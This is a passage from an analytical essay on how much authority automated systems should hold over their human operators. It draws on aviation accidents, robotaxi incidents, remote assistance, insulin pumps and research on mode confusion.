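The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) follows this logic. It is meant to prevent crashes in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, usually because the pilot is distracted, disoriented or unconscious. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. The software compares the aircraft's position and projected path with a digital map of the terrain. If it predicts an impact, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up "at the last instant", as the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) puts it.

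The engineers followed three rules, in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid the ground. Avoiding the ground is the system's whole purpose, but it comes last because fighter pilots often dive at the ground deliberately. If the software pulled up during a bombing run, it could spoil the attack or put the aircraft in the path of another, and pilots would soon switch it off. The first two rules keep both *C* and the number of false alarms low.

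The pilot can override Auto GCAS but doesn't have to do anything to trigger it, according to Defense One's *Lifesaving Auto GCAS Software being integrated into first F-35s* (2020), an article sponsored by the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin. In a case described in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor*, a pilot from an allied country lost consciousness during a training manoeuvre, and the system took over and rolled the F-16 upright. Software at level 5 of the ten-level scale would not have prevented a crash, because it needs the operator's approval before it acts.

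AFRL's undated web page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014, the highest count on the page. Before the system entered service, testers recorded 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 flights without a failure, according to Air Combat Command. By the rule of three, the failure rate in test conditions is below about 1 in 560 recoveries.

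Both figures concern *B*. The case for the system also depends on how often it takes control needlessly in ordinary service and how much harm that does, and a count of saves includes neither. But each correct override saves a pilot's life, so needless overrides would have to be very frequent or very harmful to outweigh the benefit. AFRL's estimate that the system can prevent 98% of these crashes is harder to assess because AFRL helped develop the system.

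### An override that kept coming back

MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX also acted without asking the pilots, but its stakes were almost the reverse. It was meant to make the MAX handle like earlier 737s at high angles of attack, which airline pilots rarely reach. When it detected a high angle, it pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. A correct activation therefore brought a modest benefit, while a wrong one near the ground could be fatal. If *C* is 100 times *B*, the machine should override only when it is more than 99% likely to be right.

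Boeing first designed MCAS to move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees per activation. It raised this limit to 2.5 degrees during development so that MCAS would also work at low speed, and delivered the aircraft with the higher limit. The stabiliser could move just under 5 degrees in the nose-down direction, so the change cut the number of activations needed to reach the end of that range from about eight to two. Boeing set no cumulative limit on activations.

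MCAS relied on data from a single angle-of-attack sensor, according to Fierce Electronics' *Boeing allowed “culture of concealment” in 737 MAX design, report says*. So a faulty sensor could produce a false alarm that never ended. The pilots could stop an activation with the trim switches on the control column, but MCAS acted again five seconds after they released the switches if the reading was still high. In October 2018, the crew of Lion Air flight 610 countered it more than 20 times before they lost control. Each correction was further evidence that the alarm was false, but the software did not use it. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed less than five months later, and the two accidents killed 346 people, according to the House Transportation Committee's *Nearly One Year After Launching Its Boeing 737 MAX Investigation* (2020).

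Pilots could stop MCAS with two switches on the centre console that disconnected the stabiliser's electric motor. They could then turn a wheel by hand to bring the nose back up. The Ethiopian crew used the switches, but by then the aircraft was flying so fast that the air loads on the stabiliser made the wheel very hard to turn. The crew restored electric power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

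Pilots could not stop MCAS in the more natural way, by pulling back on the control column. On earlier 737s, this interrupted any automatic nose-down movement of the stabiliser, but Boeing bypassed that feature for MCAS, which had to work while a pilot was pulling. The column still moved the elevator, a smaller surface on the stabiliser's trailing edge, but the stabiliser could overpower it. When that happened, the pilots had the authority to overrule MCAS but lacked the physical means. An international panel of aviation authorities later concluded that closer scrutiny would probably have revealed this problem.

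The pilots also lacked information about MCAS. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* recounts that Boeing asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in March 2016 for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' operations manual and training material, and that the FAA agreed. Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, later said the company wanted to give pilots what they needed to fly the aircraft without teaching them the details of its systems. Minutes of a 2013 meeting suggest another motive. Boeing employees worried that presenting MCAS as a new function would mean a "greater certification and training impact", and planned to describe it outside the company as an addition to an older system.

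Boeing replied that it had repeatedly disclosed MCAS to regulators and customers. The committee accepted that the FAA had received information about MCAS, including some that described the function as new. But Boeing never told the FAA that one of its test pilots had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted activation in a simulator and found the condition "catastrophic". After the Lion Air crash, Boeing's first bulletin to airlines and the FAA's emergency directive did not mention MCAS. Boeing explained the function to airlines on 10 November 2018, 12 days after the crash.

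Boeing redesigned MCAS so that pilots can override it. The system now compares two sensors and doesn't activate if they disagree. It acts only once each time the angle of attack rises too high, and it can't move the stabiliser further than the pilots can counter with the column alone. The first change makes a wrong activation less likely, and the other two reduce the harm if one happens.

### An emergency left to the person

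A developer worried about false alarms can instead leave emergencies to the operator, as Uber did with the test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on the evening of 18 March 2018. The car, a Volvo SUV fitted with Uber's experimental driving system, had one operator behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

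The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact as she pushed a bicycle across the road. It classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian, because its design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time it changed the classification, it discarded the record of her movement, so it kept failing to predict that she would walk into the car's path. It detected an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact.

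Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or braking that increased faster than 5 metres per second squared each second. In an emergency, the software held off braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. It did not alert the operator during that second. If braking within both limits could still prevent the collision after the delay, the car braked. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed gently, without braking hard to make the crash less severe.

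In Tempe, the alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator had been looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television programme, according to records. She took hold of the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

Uber said it had added the delay because false alarms might make the car brake or swerve violently. That is a real risk, since the car behind might run into it. But if a false alarm does a hundredth as much harm as hitting a pedestrian, the car should brake once the chance of hitting one exceeds about 1%. Auto GCAS also waits to avoid false alarms, but it stops waiting while its manoeuvre can still succeed, whereas Uber's software waited for one second of the last 1.2 before the crash.

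Removing the delay alone would not have helped much. When the system recognised the emergency, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact and travelling at 43 miles per hour. With Uber's cap on how quickly braking could build up, the car would still have hit Herzberg at 30 miles per hour or more, on a rough calculation that ignores her movement. After the crash, Uber allowed braking to build up four times as fast, which would have reduced the impact speed to a little over 20 miles per hour.

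The Volvo had its own emergency braking system, but it was switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber did this because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brake module had no rule for which command to follow if both systems sent braking commands at once. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path. Its system avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed perfect sensors, so the real results might have been worse, but the simulation suggests that Uber avoided a conflict between the two braking systems by disabling the better one. When Uber resumed testing, it kept Volvo's system on and gave priority to one system or the other depending on the situation.

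Uber also removed the one-second delay and said that this had not caused more false alarms. By then it was testing at no more than 25 miles per hour on a one-mile loop, so this is little evidence of what would happen on faster roads.

The NTSB judged that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity, and named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's weak supervision of its operators and failure to guard against their growing complacency among the contributing factors. Uber had underestimated the benefit of automatic braking because it assumed the operator would nearly always brake instead.

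### Two orders at once

On the night of 1 July 2002, a flight crew had to choose whether to obey a person or a machine. A Tupolev 154 carrying 69 people and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots were on crossing paths at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. The Swiss air traffic controller responsible for both noticed the danger late. Germany's accident investigation bureau, the BFU, describes the sequence of events in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

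| Time before collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 43 seconds | The controller starts telling the Tupolev to descend |
| About 35 seconds | The collision-avoidance system tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 29 seconds | The controller repeats his order, and the Tupolev's crew acknowledges it |
| 22 seconds | The system tells the Boeing to descend faster |
| 8 seconds | The system tells the Tupolev to climb faster |
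| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people |

The system, called TCAS, exchanges data between two aircraft so that it can tell them to move in opposite directions, and the pilots then fly the manoeuvre. In the Tupolev, a third pilot pointed out that the system was telling them to climb. The instructor in command answered, "He is guiding us down", meaning the controller.

The planes collided because the Tupolev's crew followed the controller while the Boeing's crew followed TCAS. Either source would have kept them apart if both crews had followed it. If the Boeing had stayed at 36,000 feet, the descending Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below it. They would also have missed if the Tupolev had climbed while the Boeing descended.

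TCAS can reverse its orders, but its designers allowed this only after the aircraft had separated by more than 100 feet in the new direction, because frequent reversals would have undermined pilots' trust. Both aircraft were descending together, so they never met that condition.

The controller could not correct the mistake either. He was working alone at two workstations, and technicians had switched off his main phone line and visual collision warning. TCAS did not transmit its orders to the ground, and he missed the Boeing crew's radio message that they were descending.

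Nobody had given the Tupolev's crew a clear rule for what to do when the controller and TCAS disagreed. Their operations manual treated the controller's instructions as more important than TCAS for avoiding collisions. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) told pilots that nothing in its procedures should stop them from using their "best judgement and full authority". BFU considered this freedom a mistake. It accepted in principle that pilots should make the final decision, but argued that in this situation they had "no better basis" for it than TCAS provided. The aircraft were closing at about 700 knots in the dark, and the controller had told the Tupolev's crew that the other aircraft was on their right when it was on their left. The crew's disagreement with TCAS was therefore very weak evidence that TCAS was wrong.

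*Delegation for authority and autonomy* (Lee and Bass, 2014) uses a case based on Überlingen to model how people and machines assign work to one another. In the model, the controller and TCAS delegate conflicting manoeuvres to one crew. The other crew receives a delegation only from TCAS, and carrying it out makes the controller's instruction to the first crew dangerous. The hazard can't be found by examining either delegation alone, because it depends on what the other aircraft has been told and when. Lee and Bass conclude that methods for modelling delegation need to cover such linked assignments. Their case study describes the failure well but does not test a remedy.

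To set a fixed order of priority, BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to obey TCAS even against a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. ICAO has since adopted such a rule. The European air traffic organisation Eurocontrol also ranks TCAS orders above everything except fundamentals such as avoiding the ground, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*. Pilots still hold the controls and can physically disobey, but the rule limits their authority to do so. This limit matters most when a second crew is relying on them to comply.

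### Must a person always be able to override?

Many engineers and regulators hold that a person must always be able to override a machine, as the law required for the HAVEit car. All three fatal cases described here met this principle, at least formally, yet 418 people died in them. The MAX had cutout switches, the operator in Tempe could take over by touching the brake, and the Tupolev's crew flew the aircraft by hand.

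An override helps only if the operator knows that the function exists, notices that it is wrong, and has the time and physical means to counter it. The MAX's pilots were short of nearly all of these, and the operator in Tempe wasn't watching. The crew at Überlingen had the means but no good reason to think they knew better than the collision-avoidance system. Auto GCAS, by contrast, saves pilots who do nothing, and only conscious pilots can use its override.

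The cases therefore support giving people an override, but they don't support making the machine wait for people or treating every human command as correct. They provide little evidence about what happens when people have no override. The Qantas accident is better evidence of that, because for a short time the pilots could not stop the computers from pitching the nose down.

Sometimes the person is the hazard, which is why few people would want a patient to be able to override the limit on a morphine pump. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out of the cockpit and set the autopilot to descend into the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. A hard limit based on a terrain map might have prevented this, but a system like Auto GCAS, which lets whoever is flying override it, might not have. Yet if an aircraft had a false position reading and was running out of fuel, the same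 hard limit could kill everyone on board by preventing the crew from descending to a runway.

A hard limit is easier to justify when a mistaken refusal leaves the machine somewhere safe. If a faulty position reading stops the inspection drone 20 metres short of the fence, the drone can hover until someone fixes the problem, and the shift manager loses only a few photographs. An airliner can't stop and wait in mid-air, which strengthens Boeing's case for soft limits and makes false sensor readings more dangerous under Airbus's hard limits.

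A limit can also be hard for one person and soft for another. A nurse may be able to raise a dose that the patient cannot change. At the plant, the operator might have no way past the fence, while the shift manager could move it by changing the grant. The limit on the crew's airspace could be soft for the operator, who could override it only after confirming that the crew had asked for the drone.

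The crane needs a different arrangement. If its jib swings towards the drone, the drone should move away without asking, because the operator may not be looking and a needless dodge does little harm in open air. But if the operator can see that the software has misjudged where the crane is and is backing the drone into a tower, they should be able to stop it just by pushing the stick the other way.

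## What should a machine do when it reaches the limit of its authority?

Pushing the stick the other way works only if the radio link is up and the operator is watching. Otherwise the drone has to follow instructions that people wrote beforehand, and it also needs them when it reaches a limit of its grant. Suppose the wind rises above the grant's limit of 6 metres per second halfway through a flight. The drone is no longer permitted to fly, but it is 20 metres up and has to fly further however it ends the flight.

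A grant therefore has to include authority to abandon the task, and in some respects this has to be wider than the authority to perform it. The shift manager might let the drone fly in any wind, use the last 30% of its battery and stay in the air past 22:00 for as long as it takes to land. A machine's fallback is what it does when it can no longer continue within its grant, and there are five main kinds.

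| Fallback | The inspection drone | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Hovers, or lands where it is | The spot stays safe until help comes |
| Continue with less | Finishes the round slowly, away from hot pipes | The drone can still manage the smaller task |
| Return | Flies back to its pad | A clear route and enough battery |
| Hand over | Lets the operator steer | A working link and an operator who is ready |
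| Ask | Sends a picture and a question, then waits | A correct answer that arrives in time |

Designers usually combine these responses. The drone might ask, return if nobody answers within a minute, and land on the nearest flat roof if the battery won't last. The final step has to be one the drone can carry out without help.

### When stopping is dangerous

When a road vehicle can't or shouldn't continue its trip, its fallback should bring it to a minimal risk condition, which SAE's J3016 standard describes as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. A Level 3 car may rely on a driver to take over, but a Level 4 car must be able to reach this condition by itself.

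The standard doesn't say how good the stopping place has to be. The law scholar Bryant Walker Smith writes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that he has pushed for four years to add a minimum requirement. He says a car that waits for remote help by pausing in an active lane, where a human driver wouldn't, should arguably count as Level 3.

Whether to stop at once depends largely on how long the machine will be there. Let *λ* be the chance per minute that something hits the stopped car, *T* the number of minutes until it moves again, and *r* the risk of driving on to a better place. For small risks, stopping at once is safer if

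*λT* < *r*.

Suppose a car stopped in a freeway lane has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being hit each minute, and driving to the next exit with a damaged sensor has a 1 in 100 risk. Stopping is safer only if somebody moves the car within 10 minutes. On a quiet street, *λ* might be a hundred times lower, and the car could wait for hours. Designers have little influence over *T*, which depends on traffic and tow trucks. In the US 101 case, the SUV pulling around the stopped Waymo hit the pickup after little more than two minutes.

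A stop may not be stable either, because a machine can run out of power while it waits. Popa (2026) reports in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* that Waymo cars in San Francisco ran out of charge in holiday gridlock on 4 July 2026 and blocked traffic. A car with an empty battery can't move even when the road clears.

Robotaxis have erred in floods both by driving on and by stopping. In May 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles after one drove onto a flooded road in San Antonio, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). In November, Waymo cars stopped during flooding in San Francisco. One was in the lane with the least water and blocked it for everyone else, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026). The city's mayor counted at least five stranded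 cars.

Stopping can be dangerous with other machines too. The European Train Control System can mark tunnels and viaducts as places where a train should avoid stopping, because passengers would struggle to escape. An insulin pump can stop at any moment, but a person with type 1 diabetes who gets no insulin may become dangerously ill within hours.

### Drones that lose their link

A drone that loses its radio link can't ask its operator for instructions or hand over control, so somebody has to choose another fallback before take-off. Consumer drones commonly let the owner choose between hovering, landing and returning to the take-off point. A returning drone typically climbs to a preset height, flies straight back and lands.

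At the chemical plant, flying home could break several limits in the grant. If the tallest tower is 55 metres high, a return height of 60 metres clears it but breaks the drone's 40-metre ceiling. A straight line home may pass through the crane's reach. And a drone that flies at 5 metres per second through the air makes no progress against a wind of 6 metres per second. The shift manager therefore has to specify a route home as well as a destination, allow a higher speed for the return, and revise the route whenever the crane moves.

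She also has to decide how long the link must be down before the drone starts to return. If it turned back after ten seconds without a signal, it would abandon every round at the steel tower that blocks its radio for ninety seconds.

Large drones that share airspace with other aircraft carry a stored lost-link plan to follow if they lose contact with their operators. A drone might fly to a set point, circle there while it tries to reconnect, and then fly to a landing site. In the United States, it can also alert air traffic controllers to the lost link by transmitting the code 7400. The controllers then keep other aircraft away from the planned route, so a drone that improvised a shorter route could cause a collision.

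The plan a drone follows when it loses its control link is software, and it can fail. In August 2010, a US Navy Fire Scout, a helicopter drone, lost its link over Maryland. A software fault kept it from following its lost-link plan, and it flew about 23 miles into the restricted airspace around Washington before its operators regained control and landed it. A year earlier, operators had lost control of a Reaper drone over Afghanistan, and an American fighter shot it down because it was about to leave the country.

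A fallback that starts only when the link breaks also misses cases where the link works but nobody answers. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, has a broader rule. *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) states that if, for any reason, a remote specialist does not respond to a truck's request, the truck should carry out a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. This is Aurora's own description of its design, in a letter to Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts, who had asked seven companies how they support driverless vehicles remotely.

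### The car that moved again

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Cruise's lawyers later hired the engineering firm Exponent to reconstruct what happened.

The car braked, but it hit the woman at about 19 miles per hour and stopped with her underneath. Its software registered the collision but wrongly classified it as a side impact. Cruise had designed the car to clear the lane after a side impact if it could, so it drove towards the kerb, dragging the woman about 20 feet and reaching almost 8 miles per hour. It stopped for good only when the software detected that a wheel was turning abnormally. One camera had her legs in view, but the software failed to keep track of them. She survived with serious injuries.

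The car moved the second time to try to reach a minimal risk condition. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known there had been an impact and would not have driven on without checking. Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars so that they would stay where they were after a similar collision.

A car that has scraped a barrier on a freeway should usually move out of the way. But dragging a trapped person is far worse than blocking a city street for a few minutes. If it is 1,000 times worse, the car should stay still whenever the chance that somebody is underneath exceeds about 0.1%. After hitting a pedestrian, few cars could establish from their own sensors that the chance is lower than that.

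A Waymo car that hit a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026 did things in a safer order. It braked to a stop in the traffic lane. A remote agent called the emergency services before giving the car directions to the kerb, according to the NTSB. The child reported minor injuries. But Waymo's letter to Markey describes a system that should pull over after detecting a collision, even if no person has confirmed it. That rule has the same weakness as Cruise's unless the car can tell when someone may be trapped.

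### Advice from a distance

The agent in Santa Monica was providing remote assistance, in which a distant person advises a machine that keeps control of its own movement. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), a car sends a question to a pool of agents, one of them answers, and the car uses or rejects the answer. The agents don't watch particular cars. The questions range from whether the cabin is clean to which path the car should take round an obstacle.

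In one example from Waymo's letter, an agent suggested a route, but the car overruled the agent's timing and waited because a cyclist was about to cross the route. Waymo also says its cars resolve the vast majority of their questions before an agent answers.

At some companies, agents have more authority than this. May Mobility's agents can approve manoeuvres outside the vehicle's pre-approved driving behaviour, so each approval is a small, temporary extension of the grant. The vehicle must still check the manoeuvre and may refuse it. Tesla lets its staff steer a car directly as a last resort. They can take control only when the car is moving at 2 miles per hour or less, and can then drive it at no more than 10. Waymo has a tool that lets an agent prompt a stopped car to move onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 miles per hour, but the company said in February 2026 that nobody had used the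 tool outside training.

Direct control can clear a blocked road, but it makes a person responsible for steering while watching a delayed picture. Waymo puts the median one-way delay at 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those in the Philippines. A car moving at 25 miles per hour travels 2.8 metres in 250 milliseconds. The delay matters a great deal for steering but has little effect on an agent who only tells the car whether a road is closed. Waymo says the whole exchange, including the agent's thinking time, takes "a matter of seconds".

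*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a March 2026 report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey on the companies' answers, treats the transmission delay as a serious risk. Companies disclosed average one-way delays of about 100 to 300 milliseconds, and May Mobility's worst case was 500 milliseconds. The report cites research that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that no research has established what delay is dangerous for remote assistance.

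None of the seven companies would disclose how often its remote staff help its cars. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide for about 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Outsiders can't tell whether that is enough without knowing how many questions the cars send. Senator Markey has asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) to investigate, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*.

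### The wrong answer about a school bus

A case in Austin, Texas, casts doubt on what all seven companies told Markey, that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. On the morning of 12 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. The NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes these events but gives no probable cause.

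It seems unlikely that a slow connection or an agent without an American driving licence, the two explanations Markey's office asks about, caused the mistake. The agent was in Michigan, and Waymo's staff without American licences work in the Philippines. The car had already stopped for the bus when it sent the question, and the bus's arms were still out when the car left, so a picture a fraction of a second old would have shown much the same scene.

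The case does expose a weakness in the idea that a car can reject bad advice. The car can check an agent's suggested path against its sensor data, but it has less information for checking the agent's answer to a question of fact, because it sent the question when its own evidence was inconclusive.

It could still weigh the answer against that evidence. Suppose the car is 90% sure that the signals are active, and agents give the wrong answer 2% of the time. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is

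(0.9 × 0.02) / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) ≈ 0.16.

If passing a loading school bus is 100 times worse than waiting needlessly, the car should go only when that chance is below about 1%, so it should stay where it is. A second "No" from another agent would bring the chance down to 0.4%, provided the two make mistakes independently. They might not, since both would be looking at the same pictures. (These figures are invented, and Waymo hasn't published how its cars weigh an agent's answer.)

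Waymo's trouble with school buses came partly from its software, not only from human error. In December 2025 it recalled the software because cars that had stopped for a bus sometimes set off again before the bus had turned off its signals, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that NHTSA began reviewing the fix in November 2026 because most of the known violations came after Waymo said it had installed it. Waymo replied that it had improved the cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March.

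### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask an agent for confirmation before crossing. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* says the company introduced this check as a precaution when its fleet was small.

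Waymo (2026) described the day in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area. For the first few hours, they crossed dark junctions without much trouble. At about 3 pm, Waymo began recalling some cars because its depots had lost power. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose far above their usual level. Agents took longer to answer, and some cars stood at junctions until they got a reply. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm and told cars to park or return to their depots.

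The filing lists 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. The commission defines such a stop as one in which the car can't proceed without outside help, though Waymo says this is hard to determine in every case. In total, the cars stood still for at least 53 hours. Some stops happened away from dark signals, and some were due to ordinary congestion. In more than 96% of cases, the car eventually drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the rest, which fits the more than 60 cars that city officials reported at a hearing in March 2026.

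The commission had also asked how long the stops lasted, but Waymo didn't give their durations or the number of requests, so outsiders can't calculate how overloaded the agents were. Waymo also couldn't say how the stops affected the emergency services, except that first responders had moved two cars by hand. At the hearing, a city supervisor showed video of fire trucks and buses stuck behind Waymos, according to Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*.

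A fallback for a lost connection would not have helped here, because the agents could still reach the cars but were slow to respond. On the ten-level scale, confirmation at a dark signal worked like level 5, where the machine acts only if a person approves. That is sensible when an answer takes a few seconds, but when it takes minutes, the car needs a deadline after which it does something else, such as turning off the road and parking.

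### How a queue gets out of hand

This example shows how 70 agents could fall behind. Waymo reported having 70 on duty two months after the blackout, and the other inputs are invented. If 800 cars each send a request every 5 minutes, 160 requests arrive per minute. If each request takes an agent 30 seconds, 70 agents can answer 140 per minute, so the queue grows by 20 per minute.

If that continued from 5:00 to 5:55 pm, 1,100 requests would be waiting, more than the number of cars. That can't happen if each car waits for an answer before sending another request, because a waiting car adds nothing to the queue. The queue then stops growing when 700 cars are moving, because they send 140 requests per minute, which is as many as the agents can answer. Agents are dealing with 70 of the other 100 cars, and the remaining 30 wait an average of 13 seconds each, so a small overload does little harm.

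But suppose a large power outage leaves most junctions dark, and each car needs another answer one minute after its last. Requests from 140 moving cars then keep every agent busy. Another 70 cars are getting answers, and the remaining 590 wait more than 4 minutes on average. If the scenes also become more confusing, so that each request takes a minute, the average wait rises to more than 9 minutes.

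Smith noticed in pictures from the blackout that some Waymos were also blocking other Waymos, so agents may have needed to free particular cars first. He speculates that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests could have made the delays build on themselves. In a first-come, first-served queue, a car blocking a fire station would have to wait behind 500 cars that are blocking nobody if their requests came in first.

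A company that hires enough agents for average demand can still have too few in an emergency. With 3,000 cars and requests that take 30 seconds each, 70 agents can keep up as long as the average car sends a request no more than once every 21 minutes. That may be ample on a normal day, when cars run into difficulty independently, but a blackout gives hundreds of cars the same difficulty at once.

A sudden rise in questions about dark signals now triggers an internal alert at Waymo, which should help it suspend the service faster than the 55 minutes it took before. Waymo can also mark an area as blacked out, and its product director told the hearing that cars there no longer need to contact an agent at a dark signal. Cutting requests by an eighth would be enough to stop the queue from growing in the first illustration.

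The second change widens the cars' authority in the conditions where driving is hardest. Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, some of them after an agent had confirmed that it was safe. Even if none of those crossings led to a crash, the crash rate could still be as high as about 1 in 2,300 by the rule of three, so those crossings alone don't justify dropping the check. Waymo also has to recognise the blackout and mark the right area. The change addresses only dark signals, but cars can also stop for other reasons. During the flood in November 2026, a car stopped at a submerged junction, and staff took half an hour to move it remotely into the right-hand lane, according to a passenger's account in Infobae.

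### Handing back too often

Early automated insulin pumps show what can happen when a machine returns control to a person day after day. The first hybrid closed-loop system on the market, Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, reached American patients in 2017. It adjusted background insulin every five minutes based on glucose sensor readings, but users still had to enter their meals.

The pump left its automatic mode if it had delivered insulin at its maximum rate for four hours or its minimum rate for two and a half, if glucose stayed very high, or if the user missed a calibration, which required a finger-prick blood test. In some of these cases, it first delivered insulin at a fixed, cautious rate for up to 90 minutes and then returned to manual mode. Each rule had a reason; hours at the maximum rate, for example, may mean that the sensor is wrong, and more insulin could then be dangerous.

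But every exit gave the user work to do, sometimes in the middle of the night. Berget and colleagues (2020) followed 92 children and young adults who started on the 670G at one Colorado clinic. They used automatic mode about 66% of the time in the first month and about 51% by the sixth. Around 30% had given it up, and the reasons they gave most often were calibrations, alarms and the time it took to keep the system working. Older users may have been more persistent.

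A cautious limit can therefore reduce safety overall. Suppose a looser rule makes automatic mode 10% less beneficial per hour but keeps it running 90% of the time instead of 51%. The user still gets about 1.6 times the total benefit. Even a few severe overdoses under the looser rule would change that result, so designers have to measure harm as well as time in automatic mode.

Later pumps gave people fewer reasons to leave automatic mode. Tandem's Control-IQ used a sensor that needed no routine finger-prick calibration. In a six-month trial published in 2019, the system was in automatic mode for a median of 90% of the time. Trial volunteers get more support than ordinary patients, so comparing this figure directly with the Colorado clinic's exaggerates the improvement. Medtronic's next system, the 780G, can stay in automatic mode at the maximum rate for up to seven hours, compared with four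 for its predecessor.

A fairer test was a trial in which 113 teenagers and young adults used both the 670G and a newer Medtronic algorithm for three months each. Time in automatic mode rose from about 75% with the 670G to about 86% with the newer algorithm, and they spent less of the day with high glucose. They spent no more time with dangerously low glucose, the main harm the 670G's stricter exits could have been preventing.

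## Can operators tell what the machine may do, and take over in time?

When an insulin pump leaves automatic mode at three in the morning, its user has to wake up, realise that the pump has stopped adjusting the dose, and act before their glucose reaches a dangerous level. Operators of cars, aircraft and robots also have to notice when the machine's mode changes and respond, often with far less time. Most research on whether operators understand what a machine is doing comes from cockpits, and most research on how quickly they can take over comes from cars.

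### Mode confusion

A mode is a setting that changes how a machine behaves or responds to commands. Suppose pushing the stick forward moves the inspection drone in one mode and tilts its camera in another. An operator who forgets which mode is active may fly the drone into the pipe they meant to look at. *Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a chapter in the textbook *Behind Human Error*, treats this kind of mistake as a joint failure of person and machine. The person has to lose track of the mode, and the machine has to respond differently to the same input in different modes.

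Modes often determine who controls what, so an operator confused about the mode may also be confused about the machine's authority. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, tested this with 20 airline pilots, who each flew a simulated Boeing 737-300 from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had considerable experience on the aircraft, and six were finishing their training on it.

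Just before take-off, the experimenters asked each pilot how to abort it at 40 knots. Below 64 knots, the autothrottle pushes the thrust levers to take-off power, so if a pilot pulls them back without disconnecting it, they move forward again. Sixteen of the 20 pilots said they would pull the levers back, reverse the engines and brake, but didn't mention the autothrottle. Three of them realised they had left it out when asked about it directly. One of the four who answered correctly thought he was following standard procedure and didn't know the reason for it. The pilots only described the manoeuvre, and two said they would hold the levers back by hand, so some might have coped in a real aircraft. But as the aircraft accelerated down the runway, they would have had to work out why the levers were moving.

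In another test, seven pilots knew no way to disengage the approach mode once the aircraft had locked on to the radio beams that guide it to the runway. Another seven named at least one method that worked and at least one that didn't. Trying methods in turn could take too long if a controller had just ordered them to turn away from another aircraft. When the experimenters simulated the loss of the beam that guides the descent, its indicator disappeared from the main display. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, even though they were looking straight at that display. A drone operator could likewise miss a lost permission if the screen signalled it by removing a green icon.

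Experience helped with only some tasks. Five of the six trainees forgot at least once to engage a mode after typing in a new target, compared with two of the 14 experienced pilots. But the two groups differed greatly on only three of the scenario's tasks, which did not include aborting the take-off. Airline pilots rarely abort a take-off at low speed, so years of ordinary flying may never expose a gap in their knowledge. "I never knew that I did not know this," one said afterwards. Asking operators in a survey whether they understand a machine will miss gaps of this kind.

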